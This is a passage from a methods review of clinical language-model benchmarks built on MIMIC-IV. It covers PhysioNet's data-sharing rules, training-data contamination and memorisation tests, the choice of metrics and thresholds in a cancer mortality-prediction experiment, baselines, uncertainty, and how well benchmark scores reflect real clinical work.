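Read literally, the ban and the conditions contradict each other. The most natural reading is that ordinary use of a chatbot or API is forbidden, while a verified no-retention arrangement is acceptable at the researcher's own risk. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested Azure OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude. PhysioNet now endorses no platform, and its *Latest News* (2026) lists no newer rule on language models up to late November 2026.

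Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) give an example of how to comply in *EarlyDx*, a benchmark in which models name an emergency patient's diagnoses at the moment of admission. They ran GPT-5.5 through Azure with human review switched off, and Claude Opus 4.8 under a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic. They sent only the 6,975 test cases to these services and used local models for work on the full set of 154,834 visits. For ClinicRealm, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek's own API and report an exemption from human review. Under the current rules, they would also have to verify that DeepSeek neither kept the notes nor trained on them. DeepSeek's models are open, so a group with enough hardware could avoid the problem by running them locally.

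PhysioNet also limits what benchmark developers may release. Under its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), researchers should treat any dataset or model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and share it only on PhysioNet, under the original agreement. PhysioNet licenses the data only for scientific research and asks researchers to make the code behind their publications open. In practice, developers can publish a benchmark's code, prompts and overall scores openly but can share its cases and any models fine-tuned on them only with approved users, as Li and colleagues do.

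Not every release follows PhysioNet's guidelines. *Osler* (Balachandran, 2026) released two models to the public, although about 35% of their training examples came from MIMIC-IV. Balachandran kept the training data private and checked the models for memorised records, but the guidelines make no exception for models that pass such a check. Yu and colleagues plan to release SUP-MIMIC under the MIT License "for non-commercial academic research purposes", although that license permits commercial use. The license would be harmless for code, but would conflict with the guidelines if the release included patients' measurements.

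### The models behind the published scores

In December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. No study in the table reports results for any of them.

| Study | Main models | Sizes, in parameters | Compared with December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalBench, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | Undisclosed | Slightly older versions |
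| ClinLens, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Undisclosed | Slightly older versions |
| Li and colleagues' EarlyDx, July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2, Nemotron | 550 billion for Nemotron | One major version behind |
| PhysAssistBench, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GLM-5 | Mostly undisclosed | One major version behind |
| Eng and colleagues, September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 | Mostly undisclosed | One major version behind |
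| Zhu and colleagues' ClinicRealm, 2025–2026 | GPT-5, o3-mini-high, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o | 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1 | One to two and a half years older |
| Yu and colleagues' SUP-MIMIC, August 2026 | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.7 | 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3 | Up to two and a half years older |
| MedHELM, 2026 | DeepSeek R1 and eight others | 671 billion for DeepSeek R1 | About two years older |
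| Zhu and colleagues' HINDAUDIT, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 | 7–72 billion | About two years older |
| Balachandran's Osler, November 2026 | 14 open models that choose among listed options | 2–26 billion | Recent but much smaller |
| Wang and colleagues' coding study, 2026 | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5–4 billion | Older and much smaller |

A study's publication date is a poor guide to the age of the models it tests. HINDAUDIT is one of the newest studies in the table, but its models date from 2024. Zhu and colleagues ran everything locally, so no patient records went to an online service. Hardware also limited their choice of models. Their four graphics cards had 96 gigabytes of memory in total, but a model with 72 billion parameters needs about 144 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so they used a compressed version. Compression probably had little effect on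 their results, since a smaller model performed about the same with and without it.

PhysioNet's rules are only part of the reason for the gap. Several groups found an acceptable way to use commercial models, but even their studies are behind the newest models because a study takes months to finish and publish.

### What newer models could change

Some findings depend on how capable the models are. In HINDAUDIT, general models that had to invent laboratory results produced rather uninformative ones. A simple classifier trained on real results found only 16% to 32% as much evidence of the diagnosis in them as in real results, compared with 72% for results from DiagGym, which Qiu and colleagues had trained for this task. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did no better than the 32-billion version. Even so, Zhu and colleagues warn that the strongest models might not have the same weakness.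 Eng and colleagues give a similar warning about their coding agents, which often failed to search for the codes they needed.

However, using a newer model doesn't correct errors in a benchmark's labels. A newer model may even lose more points, because it will find more of the kidney injuries that coders left out, and those findings will be marked wrong. REACT-LLM's readmission test will count patients who died as "not readmitted" whichever model is tested.

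EarlyDx has both kinds of problem. Its main score covers only the emergency diagnoses for which a language model found direct evidence in the record at admission. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on the benchmark's training cases had an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.5 and 0.28 for Claude Opus 4.8. A clinician working from the same records scored 0.31 on a sample of 1,000 cases.

Claude listed 5.78 diagnoses per patient, but the answer key has only about 1.43. Even if Claude had found every recorded diagnosis, its precision could not have exceeded about 0.25 (1.43/5.78) and its F1 0.40. The same limits apply to a newer model that lists as many diagnoses. The clinician also listed more diagnoses than the key, 2.58 on average, because a doctor who has just met a patient has to consider illnesses that later tests will exclude. When Li and colleagues counted only the first five diagnoses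 from each model, Claude found 81% of the supported ones and the fine-tuned model found 54%.

The study's main conclusion is about what models can do, so newer models could overturn it. According to the study, models without fine-tuning mostly copy diagnoses that the record already names. By its count, they found 37% to 65% of the diagnoses named in the record and at most 31% of the others. But these figures don't fit the study's main results, in which Claude found 83% of all the supported diagnoses. An overall rate can't be higher than the rates for both of its parts, so the two analyses must have used different cases or matching rules, or one of them contains an error. Until someone resolves this, the claim that the models only copy is weakly supported.

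### How test data can reach a model's training

Clinical encoders are the best-documented route by which test patients could enter a model's training data. ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer were trained on MIMIC-III notes, and GatorTron's training text also included them. ClinicRealm, by Zhu and colleagues, tested all three on MIMIC-IV. MIMIC-III covers intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012 and MIMIC-IV starts in 2008, so some patients are in both. The two databases number patients differently, so outside researchers can't remove the duplicates just by matching numbers. An encoder may therefore have been trained on the discharge summary of a patient whose death it later has to predict. This would have helped the encoders in ClinicRealm, but they still did worse than the prompted models on notes, so it can't explain the prompted models' lead.

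A second route is shared datasets that developers use for training. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text tasks, gave each model part of a test case and asked for the next five tokens. It flagged a case if the model reproduced them exactly in at least three of five attempts. It flagged few cases in most datasets, but the rate was higher for Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model, on a 2018 dataset about drugs and their side effects. That dataset consists of MIMIC-III discharge summaries with added labels, and it was part of the model's training data.

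Papers themselves can leak cases. Eng and colleagues print one patient's symptoms, scan findings and correct codes, and Li and colleagues print a sample emergency record together with its diagnosis. A model trained on these papers could learn both the question and the answer. This affects only a few cases, and authors can easily avoid it by making up a patient for their example, as Zhu and colleagues did for HINDAUDIT.

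The records of the 100 patients in MIMIC-IV's public demo are more likely to be in a model's training data, because anyone can download them. EHRSQL 2024 draws all its questions from these records. A researcher who runs a benchmark through a service that trains on its users' inputs may also add the test cases to the next model's training data. PhysioNet bans the use of such services, which protects the benchmark as well as the patients.

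### Measurements of memorised text

Direct measurements are rare. The most relevant one is in EarlyDx, where Li and colleagues cut 200 radiology reports off halfway through the findings and asked three models to continue them. They compared each continuation with the real ending and also with a random report, because radiologists use many stock phrases that make even unrelated reports similar.

| Model | Longest match with the real ending, average tokens | Longest match with a random report | Exact ten-token matches with the real ending |
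|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-550B | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 3.2% |

None of the models had a ten-token match with a random report. The longest match with a real ending was 12 tokens, which could still be a stock phrase. The samples for the two commercial models were also small. The researchers reasonably conclude that they can't establish memorisation or rule out earlier exposure.

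They are less convincing when they argue that exposure did not affect the ranking. They point out that Nemotron, which had no ten-token matches, was not the weakest model. But it had the lowest F1 of the four general models, and the only model below it was a medical one with eight billion parameters. They also argue that memorisation would have helped models find diagnoses that the record doesn't name, and the models did badly on those. This argument relies on the same figures that conflict with the main results.

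Balachandran used a different test, membership inference, to find out whether a model treats its training cases differently from new ones. The test compared the models' confidence in the right answer on 2,000 MIMIC training items with their confidence on 2,000 items from later patients. If training did not affect confidence and the two groups were otherwise alike, confidence would separate them no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.50. The larger Osler model scored 0.588, and its base model, which had not had this training, scored 0.541, so the training added 0.047.

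The increase was just below the limit of 0.05 that Balachandran had set before release, but the margin of error runs from 0.032 to 0.063, so the true increase could exceed the limit. The increase for the smaller Osler model was 0.025.

Balachandran also gave the smaller model the first 128 tokens of 300 discharge notes and found no match with the real text longer than one token. This may mean that the model wrote poor continuations rather than that it had memorised nothing, because discharge notes are full of standard headings, and a model that could continue them competently should sometimes match two or three tokens by chance. Its training had only taught it to choose among answers, so it was unlikely to have learned whole passages.

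Zhu and colleagues tested DiagGym for memorisation by comparing cases held out of its training with cases that may have been included. Its simulated results contained almost the same share of the real diagnostic evidence in both groups, 70% and 72%. This is only a rough check because the groups contained different patients. None of these tests covers the strongest models of December 2026.

### What the available checks can rule out

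| Check | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each patient out of either the training or the test set | The same patient in both parts of the researchers' own data | Exposure before the researchers obtained the model |
| Test on later admission years | Test notes in an older training set, such as MIMIC-III | Exposure in models trained after the later records came out |
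| Test on private notes from another hospital | Memorised MIMIC text as the source of the score | Other reasons for a lower score, such as different patients or coding habits |
| Ask the model to continue a record | Very little, although a long match is strong evidence of memorisation | Exposure that left no word-for-word trace |

For an encoder trained on MIMIC-III, testing on admissions after 2012 guarantees that the test notes were not in its MIMIC-III training text, although earlier notes about the same patients might have been. The year of admission guarantees much less for a commercial model, because approved users have had the MIMIC-IV notes since January 2023 and the tables for 2020 to 2022 since July 2024. Only a model whose training data ends before the notes or tables were released is certain not to have been trained on them.

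Records from later years also differ in ways unrelated to memorisation. Balachandran trained on patients from before 2014 and tested on later ones, and even the original models could partly distinguish the two groups, with AUROCs of about 0.54. Balachandran attributes this to changes in wording and in the mix of cases, which could also cause a drop in accuracy on later patients.

The surest way to avoid testing a model on data it saw in training is to use records created after its training ended. MIMIC-IV's admissions end in 2022, so it can't provide such records for models trained on later data. Balachandran's benchmark includes 5,988 questions from clinical trial listings, drug labels and research papers dated March 2026 or later. These sources were new to the models, but they aren't hospital records.

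Notes from another hospital are the best substitute, but a lower score on them is hard to interpret. For example, PLM-ICD's much lower coding score on outpatient notes from elsewhere could partly reflect memorisation as well as the change in hospital and type of note. Testing a second model that has certainly never been trained on MIMIC is one way to separate these causes. If both models' scores fall by about the same amount at the new hospital, memorisation is probably not the main reason. But outside researchers don't know what the leading commercial models were trained on, so they can't be sure that any of those models would qualify as the second model.

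## Choosing metrics, thresholds and baselines

The choice of metric can decide whether a method seems to work. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the popular technique of including the notes and outcomes of similar past patients in the prompt. In a November 2026 experiment on cancer patients, this raised a model's accuracy by almost eight percentage points but made it worse at ranking patients by risk.

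### The cancer experiment

In an earlier study of this technique, a Llama-3 model's AUROC for predicting survival with glioma, a brain cancer, rose from 0.742 to 0.813 when the prompt included similar patients as examples. But the prompts with and without examples also differed in wording, and the researchers never tried examples chosen at random. The gain could have come from the wording, from having any examples at all, or from the examples' similarity to the patient.

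To separate these explanations, Zhan and colleagues used 14,164 MIMIC-IV records of patients with one of 11 cancers. Qwen3-8B read each discharge summary and predicted whether the patient would die within 90 days. Deaths totaled 2,282 (16.1%), and the rate ranged from 6.5% for breast cancer to 27.4% for pancreatic cancer. The researchers included only patients who left the hospital alive. *Paging Dr. GPT*, a 2025 study of a similar task, explains that including deaths in hospital inflates the score because they are very easy to predict.

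Two prompts had no examples. One used the earlier study's original wording, and the other matched the wording of the prompts with examples. Three more prompts each included five example patients with their outcomes: five random patients, the five most similar patients, or the five most similar with their outcomes shuffled.

The researchers split each cancer group by patient and held out 5,666 records, with 912 deaths, for the final test. They fixed their analysis plan before comparing any model's scores with the outcomes in this test set. They also decided in advance to count two prompts as equivalent if the whole 95% confidence interval for their difference in AUROC lay within 0.03 of zero. Without such a margin, readers can mistake a test too small to detect a difference for proof that there is none. The researchers had already seen early results for three cancers when they chose the margin,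 so the choice was not completely blind.

The table shows averages across the 11 cancers. The model predicted death when its score for that answer was at least 0.5, except in the row with a fitted threshold.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | Accuracy | Predicted to die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, no examples | 0.828 | 0.451 | 46.9% | 68.8% |
| Matched wording, no examples | 0.858 | 0.561 | 75.1% | 35.7% |
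| Five random patients | 0.809 | 0.477 | 82.7% | 18.4% |
| Five similar patients | 0.818 | 0.487 | 82.8% | 18.1% |
| Five similar patients, outcomes shuffled | 0.825 | 0.515 | 83.2% | 18.3% |
| Matched wording, fitted threshold | 0.858 | 0.561 | 86.5% | 8.9% |
| Survival predicted for everyone | 0.500 | 0.164 | 83.6% | 0% |

Adding similar patients as examples raised accuracy from 75.1% to 82.8%, but AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.818. Accuracy rose because the model predicted death half as often. Most patients survive, so a model that predicts death too often becomes more accurate simply by predicting it less often. Predicting survival for everyone gave a higher accuracy, 83.6%, and fitting the threshold without any examples gave 86.5%.

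Random patients raised accuracy as much as similar patients did. The difference in AUROC between the two was 0.006 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.018), well inside the margin.

The examples probably worsened the ranking because the model was influenced by the outcomes in them. It was more likely to predict death when more of the five example patients had died, even when those patients were chosen at random. The share of deaths among similar patients has some predictive value, with an AUROC of 0.72 on its own, but the patient's own summary predicts the outcome better, and the examples reduced the summary's influence on the answer. The examples also made the prompt about six times as long, which may have worsened the ranking too, but the researchers did not test a long prompt without outcomes.

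A better method of finding similar patients recovered about half the loss, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, lost less. Both models are small by current standards, and the earlier study predicted survival over much longer periods. The experiment is strong evidence that accuracy can mislead, but these limitations make it weaker evidence that similar patients never help.

### What high accuracy can hide

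The published averages imply the following counts for 1,000 patients, with equal numbers from each cancer. Of these patients, 164 die within 90 days.

| Method | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed deaths | Accuracy | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival for everyone | 0 | 0 | 164 | 83.6% | 0 |
| Death for everyone | 164 | 836 | 0 | 16.4% | 71 |
| Original wording | 161 | 527 | 3 | 46.9% | 102 |
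| Matched wording | 136 | 221 | 28 | 75.1% | 111 |
| Five similar patients | 86 | 95 | 78 | 82.8% | 75 |
| Matched wording, fitted threshold | 59 | 30 | 105 | 86.5% | 56 |

The most accurate method misses 105 of the 164 deaths. Adding similar patients removes 126 false alarms but also loses 50 correct ones.

### Choosing a threshold

Whether the 50 lost alarms matter more than the 126 avoided ones depends on what an alarm leads to. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should follow from the medical consequences. Acting at a risk of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each useful one. Net benefit applies this trade-off to the counts:

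> net benefit = correct alarms / *n* − (false alarms / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the threshold. At *t* = 10%, a false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a correct alarm. The table's last column uses this weight and gives the result per 1,000 patients. For the matched wording, the result is 136 − 221/9, or about 111.

This weight might suit an alarm that only prompts an early follow-up call. The method with the highest accuracy would then be worse than calling every patient, and the original wording, with an accuracy of 47%, would be better than adding similar patients. If an alarm could lead doctors to stop a useful treatment, false alarms should count for much more. At *t* = 50%, a false alarm counts as much as a correct one, and net benefit ranks the methods in the same order as accuracy. Ranking methods by accuracy therefore means treating a missed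 death as no worse than a false alarm.

Doctors may reasonably disagree about the right weight. For a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous, clinicians from several countries suggested risk thresholds between 5% and 40%. Researchers can plot the model's net benefit across such a range, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one.

A threshold of 0.5 on a language model's score has no special medical meaning. In the cancer experiment, the thresholds that gave the best accuracy were all 0.998 or higher. Zhan and colleagues chose them on separate patients and applied them unchanged to the test set. Choosing them on the test patients would have inflated the result. Qwen is also not the only model that overpredicts death. In *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026), a study of heart-failure patients, prompts that combined notes and tables identified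 most of the deaths but had very low precision.

### When to use each metric

AUROC suits a general comparison of how well models rank patients, before anyone has decided how to use the predictions. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang et al., 2024) shows that a rare outcome alone isn't a good reason to prefer AUPRC, though many researchers treat it as one. If a model ranks a survivor just above a patient who died, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but it raises AUPRC more when they are near the top.

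AUPRC is useful when only the highest-ranked patients will receive an intervention, for example when a palliative-care team has ten places. It is less suitable for screening, where the worst mistake is to rank a sick patient near the bottom. It can also favour groups in which the outcome is common. If Zhan and colleagues had pooled their 11 cancers, improving the ranking of pancreatic cancer patients could have raised AUPRC more than a similar improvement for breast cancer patients. They avoided this by calculating each metric separately for each cancer.

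*Metrics reloaded* (2022) counters that AUROC does not reflect precision when the outcome is rare. That is fair, but AUPRC is hard to compare across outcomes. The best model tested by Gupta and colleagues ranked patients much better for death in hospital than for readmission, yet its AUPRC was 0.333 for death and 0.556 for readmission, because only 2.8% of patients died while 21.2% were readmitted. Precision and net benefit at a realistic threshold show more directly how useful the alarms would be.

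Neither AUROC nor AUPRC reflects calibration. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for death and 0 for survival, so lower is better. Using similar patients improved the score from 0.227 to 0.144 in the cancer experiment, but giving each patient the average death rate for their cancer would have scored about 0.13, so doctors shouldn't treat the predicted risks as probabilities, with or without similar patients.

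Researchers can often correct predicted risks by recalibrating the model on a separate set of labelled patients. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) recalibrated its diabetes model after it predicted an average risk of about 21% when 6% of patients developed the disease. In *Cite What You Explore* (2026), the raw predictions of all three models had worse Brier scores than a constant prediction, and recalibration improved all three scores.

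Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. They advise against using F1 for risk models. When they recalibrated the ovarian tumour model, its risks became more accurate but its F1 got worse. (Micro-F1 and macro-F1 are still useful for medical coding, where the output is a list of codes.)

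### The baselines a claim needs

A good score means little until researchers have tried simpler methods on the same patients.

| Baseline | What it means if the language model does no better |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, or "yes" for everyone if the metric is F1 | The score is no evidence of skill |
| Logistic regression on words | Counting words may be enough |
| Tree model on structured data | The hospital's tables may be enough |
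| Fine-tuned encoder | A smaller model trained on local notes may be the better choice |
| Clinicians given the same information | There is no evidence that the model is better than doctors |

The "yes" baseline, which beat several language models at phenotyping, is also strong for readmission. *ClinicalBench*, a 2024 benchmark of predictions from MIMIC-IV that is separate from Stinard's project of the same name, reports an F1 of 24.9% for always predicting readmission, compared with 27.5% for XGBoost.

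Logistic regression on words gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a note. Zhan and colleagues trained one such model per cancer on 264 to 1,733 records. Its average AUROC was 0.831, compared with 0.858 for Qwen using the matched wording without examples. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a pooled comparison, the regression ranked patients better than the prompt with similar patients. Qwen's 0.858 is respectable for a model given no labelled examples, but a simple word-count model came close to it.

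The researchers list as a limitation that they did not test a model on structured data. Even a single field showing discharge to a hospice might have predicted death well, since 149 of the 176 test patients who went to a hospice died within 90 days. Other comparisons conflict, as they do in ClinicRealm. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) reports that zero-shot language models did far worse on MIMIC-IV than every trained model, including LightGBM, a tree model. *DeVisE* (2025) reports that language models and conventional models performed similarly at predicting death and length of stay. Differences in the strength of the baselines and the information they receive probably explain part of the disagreement.

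A fine-tuned encoder also needs a fair amount of input text. Gupta and colleagues allowed theirs up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 in ClinicRealm. Their encoder came within a point of their best model at predicting hospital readmission, but was about seven points behind at predicting in-hospital death.

A comparison with clinicians would require doctors to read the same shortened summaries and estimate each patient's risk. Yes-or-no answers would show the doctors' performance at only one threshold, so a model could look better or worse than them just because its threshold was different. Zhan and colleagues did not include doctors, so their results can't show whether Qwen predicts death better than an oncologist.

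### How much of a difference is chance

Researchers can use bootstrapping to estimate how much uncertainty in a score comes from the choice of test patients. They draw patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set, and then recalculate the score. Zhan and colleagues did this 2,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Researchers should sample patients rather than admissions, because two admissions of the same patient are not independent. Gupta and colleagues count each admission separately and average their results over three training runs. The spread across those runs measures the randomness of training, but not how the score would change with different test patients.

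Two models should also be compared patient by patient, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Suppose model A is right on 82% of 1,000 patients and model B on 80%. If only A is right on 60 patients and only B is right on 40, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0 to 4 points. Treating the two scores as coming from different patients would widen the interval to about −1.4 to 5.4 points.

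A single run may not be enough, because a model's answers can vary even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make them repeatable. *MARO* (2026) cites evidence that this variation can change how models rank. The effect was small in the cancer experiment, where switching graphics cards changed one patient's score by 0.09 but changed AUROC on 120 patients by at most 0.003. Agents can vary much more, because one different search can change every later step.

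The wording of the prompt had a far larger effect. Switching from the original to the matched wording raised accuracy by 28 points and AUROC by 0.03 without adding any examples. The original prompt asked for the "90 day survival outlook", positive or negative, without defining either term. Qwen may have answered "negative" for patients with a poor prognosis who were likely to live longer than 90 days. If the researchers had used only the original wording as their baseline, they would have attributed a 36-point gain in accuracy to the examples.

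Irrelevant details can also change a prediction. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) reports that adding clinically irrelevant facts shifted language models' estimates of hospitalisation risk, and that the first five facts had the largest effect. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) cites work in which rewording the instructions changed which model ranked first. Researchers could write several reasonable prompts in advance, run them all on every model, and report the average and range of the results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* (2026) warns that an interval based only on repeated runs is a lower bound on the uncertainty, because it omits variation due to prompts and judges.

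Testing many models or prompts makes a lucky result more likely. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, and about six pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level even if all the models were equally good. Zhan and colleagues named one main comparison in advance and corrected 12 others with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11 and so on. The correction changed one conclusion, that Qwen outperformed logistic regression on words. The interval for Qwen's lead excluded zero (0.003 to 0.025), but the corrected p-value was 0.059.

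Early results can also mislead. In the first three cancers examined, similar patients seemed to lower AUROC by 0.033 compared with random ones. Across all 11 cancers in the same development data, the difference shrank to 0.005.

None of these methods can measure how much results vary between hospitals. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) explains that resampling cannot estimate the variation between sources when all the cases in a group come from one source. The narrow intervals in the cancer experiment therefore describe what to expect from more patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, and the uncertainty for other hospitals is larger by an unknown amount.

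## From benchmark scores to clinical work

Critics of medical benchmarks often argue that the tests cover so little of clinical work that a high score overstates what a model can do. For MIMIC-IV, they base this argument on claims that researchers choose the tasks that are easiest to label, test each task alone, give the model preselected inputs, and treat one hospital as representative of all others. These practices can inflate scores but don't always, and other features of the benchmarks lower them.

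### Tasks that are easy to label

Researchers prefer tasks with ready-made labels, and the MIMIC-IV benchmarks include tasks from only about five of MedHELM's 22 kinds of medical work. But tasks that are easy to label can still be hard for models. The labels for medical coding come from a table, yet coding had the lowest scores of MedHELM's MIMIC tasks. A short program can label readmission, but the best conventional model in REACT-LLM predicted it with an AUROC of only 0.76. Models might also be very good at explaining a disease to a patient, but MIMIC-IV can't be used to test this.

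Narrow coverage therefore leaves a model's ability at the other tasks unknown, not necessarily low. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on five of the 22 kinds of work, and nobody has tested the rest. Its average across all 22 could be from 20% to 98%. Anyone who presents the 90% as its ability at "clinical work" is assuming that the 17 untested kinds are about as hard for it as the five tested ones.

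### Five linked steps

Testing each task alone is a more serious problem. For the invented man with the bile duct infection, a model might have to find the relevant history, name the likely diagnosis, order the right tests, choose an antibiotic and write a plan for the ward. Suppose it scores 90% on a separate benchmark for each step. If its errors are independent, the chance that all five steps are right is

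> 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

so about two in five patients would have at least one mistake. The result changes if the errors are related or if a clinician checks the work.

| Assumption, with the model right 90% of the time at each step | Patients with all five steps right |
|---|---|
| No patient ever has more than one error | 50% |
| Errors are independent | 59% |
| Errors are concentrated in a hard fifth of patients | 77% |
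| Any patient with one error has all five | 90% |
| Independent errors, and a clinician corrects 70% of them at each step | 86% |
| The same, but the clinician also spoils 2% of the right answers | 78% |

In the third row, the model gets each step right 99% of the time for four-fifths of patients and 54% of the time for the rest, which still averages 90%. Errors probably do cluster by patient to some extent, because a patient with vague symptoms and an incomplete record is hard to treat at every stage. In PhysAssistBench, however, the clustering was slight, since Claude Opus 4.7 passed whole sessions only a little more often than independent errors would predict.

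A mistake in one step can also cause mistakes in later steps. A benchmark for choosing antibiotics usually gives the model the right diagnosis, but in real work the model would have to use its own. A wrong diagnosis can therefore lead to more errors for the same patient, though this doesn't change the 59%, because that patient already counts as a failure. The average patient has 0.5 wrong steps if errors are independent, and 1.3 if every step after the first mistake also goes wrong. Later steps can also correct earlier mistakes, as when a blood culture shows that the first antibiotic won't work.

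The estimates in the rows with a clinician are probably optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the clinician is equally likely to catch any error. People may miss the errors that look most plausible. In the New York University study of hospital-course summaries, junior doctors who edited the model's drafts left some false statements in place. The model also saves no time if checking its five steps takes as long as doing the work.

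### Exam questions and real patients

Benchmark inputs are usually tidier than the information a doctor starts with. The older models in MIMIC-CDM lost 11 to 13 points when they had to request the evidence themselves, and HINDAUDIT found that case text written with hindsight raises scores. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tested the more general problem of construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists check this for their own tests, for example by comparing a depression questionnaire with psychiatrists' diagnoses, and Alaa and colleagues argue that benchmark makers should do the same with hospital records.

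The study examined MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam. For each question, the researchers searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten progress notes that listed the correct drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". Seven models then answered the questions and made the matching decisions for the real patients. The last column below is not in the paper. It is calculated from the other three, assuming every question had the same number of matched patients.

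| Model | Exam accuracy | Accuracy on real cases | Real cases, after a right exam answer | Real cases, after a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
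| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Every model did worse on the real cases, and exam scores did not predict how the models ranked on them. The correlation between the first two columns is about zero, although seven models are too few to measure it well.

Alaa and colleagues also conclude that a correct exam answer poorly predicts success with similar patients. That is true of GPT-4 and Chimera Llama, but four of the models were more than twice as likely to be right about a real patient if they had answered the matching exam question correctly. For those models, the exam seems to measure knowledge that matters in practice, even though it can't show which model is best.

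The drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret. The exam listed possible answers but the real cases did not, and accuracy on the exam fell when the researchers added options. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes. If the researchers counted those cases as wrong, its score of 0.28 partly reflects how often it didn't answer. The exam questions were also matched only loosely to the real cases, since a drug can appear in a patient's plan even if no one made the decision that the question tests.

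MIMIC-IV benchmarks avoid one weakness of MedQA because their notes contain the irrelevant detail that exam questions leave out. But as with MedQA, their model rankings still need to be compared with rankings on a hospital's current patients. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals test models on both public benchmarks and their own cases, then publish only the resulting validity scores so that no patient data leaves the hospital.

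### Why 44.8% and 92 are on different scales

Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (June 2026) reported that the best of 95 models scored 44.8% on *BRIDGE*, the benchmark of clinical text tasks, compared with as much as 92 on medical exams. This is the best-known result from *BRIDGE*, and according to the article it means that the model handled fewer than half of the clinical tasks.

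The 44.8% is not a share of tasks or of correct answers, however. It is an average over tasks that researchers score in different ways. An earlier version of the study, with 52 models and 87 tasks in nine languages, lists the best score for each type of task without examples:

| Type of task | Best score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | 87.6 |
| Sorting texts into categories | 69.5 |
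| Finding names of diseases, drugs and so on | 46.2 |
| Summarising | 34.7 |
| Answering questions in free text | 18.4 |
| Assigning standard codes | 9.9 |

Models do best on the first two types, which have a short list of possible answers, as an exam does. Even a good summary can score far below 100 against a reference text, so a score of 34.7 for summarising doesn't mean that about two-thirds of the summaries were bad. Adding more coding tasks to the benchmark would lower the overall score without any change in the models.

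Part of the gap also comes from unfamiliar instructions. With five randomly chosen examples in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall score rose from 43.8 to 55.5, and 51 of the 52 models improved. Five examples can't teach a model much medicine, so they must mostly have shown it what kind of answer the task required. *BRIDGE* is good evidence that models are much less reliable at some text tasks than at others, but the difference between 92 and 44.8 doesn't measure how far exams overstate clinical ability.

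### An audit of 56 benchmarks

Problems like these are easier to spot if benchmark makers document their choices. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored 56 medical benchmarks on 46 criteria, from the choice of task to long-term maintenance. One group of criteria concerns validity, including whether the content represents clinical work and whether evidence supports the makers' claims about what the test measures. A language model first scored each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, and three researchers with experience in clinical informatics corrected the scores.

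One study of medical benchmarks found that 88% did nothing about the risk that models had already trained on the test data, and 66% were not diverse or representative enough. It also found that 55% had no clear process for experts to review the data, and half didn't follow any formal medical standard, such as ICD.

These figures are based on what the benchmarks' makers published, so a sound benchmark may score low because it was poorly documented. A high score can also mislead. A MIMIC-IV coding benchmark would automatically meet the criterion on medical standards because its labels are ICD codes, but many of its errors come from those codes. The checklist is more useful for finding missing safeguards than for deciding whether a model's benchmark score predicts its performance with patients.

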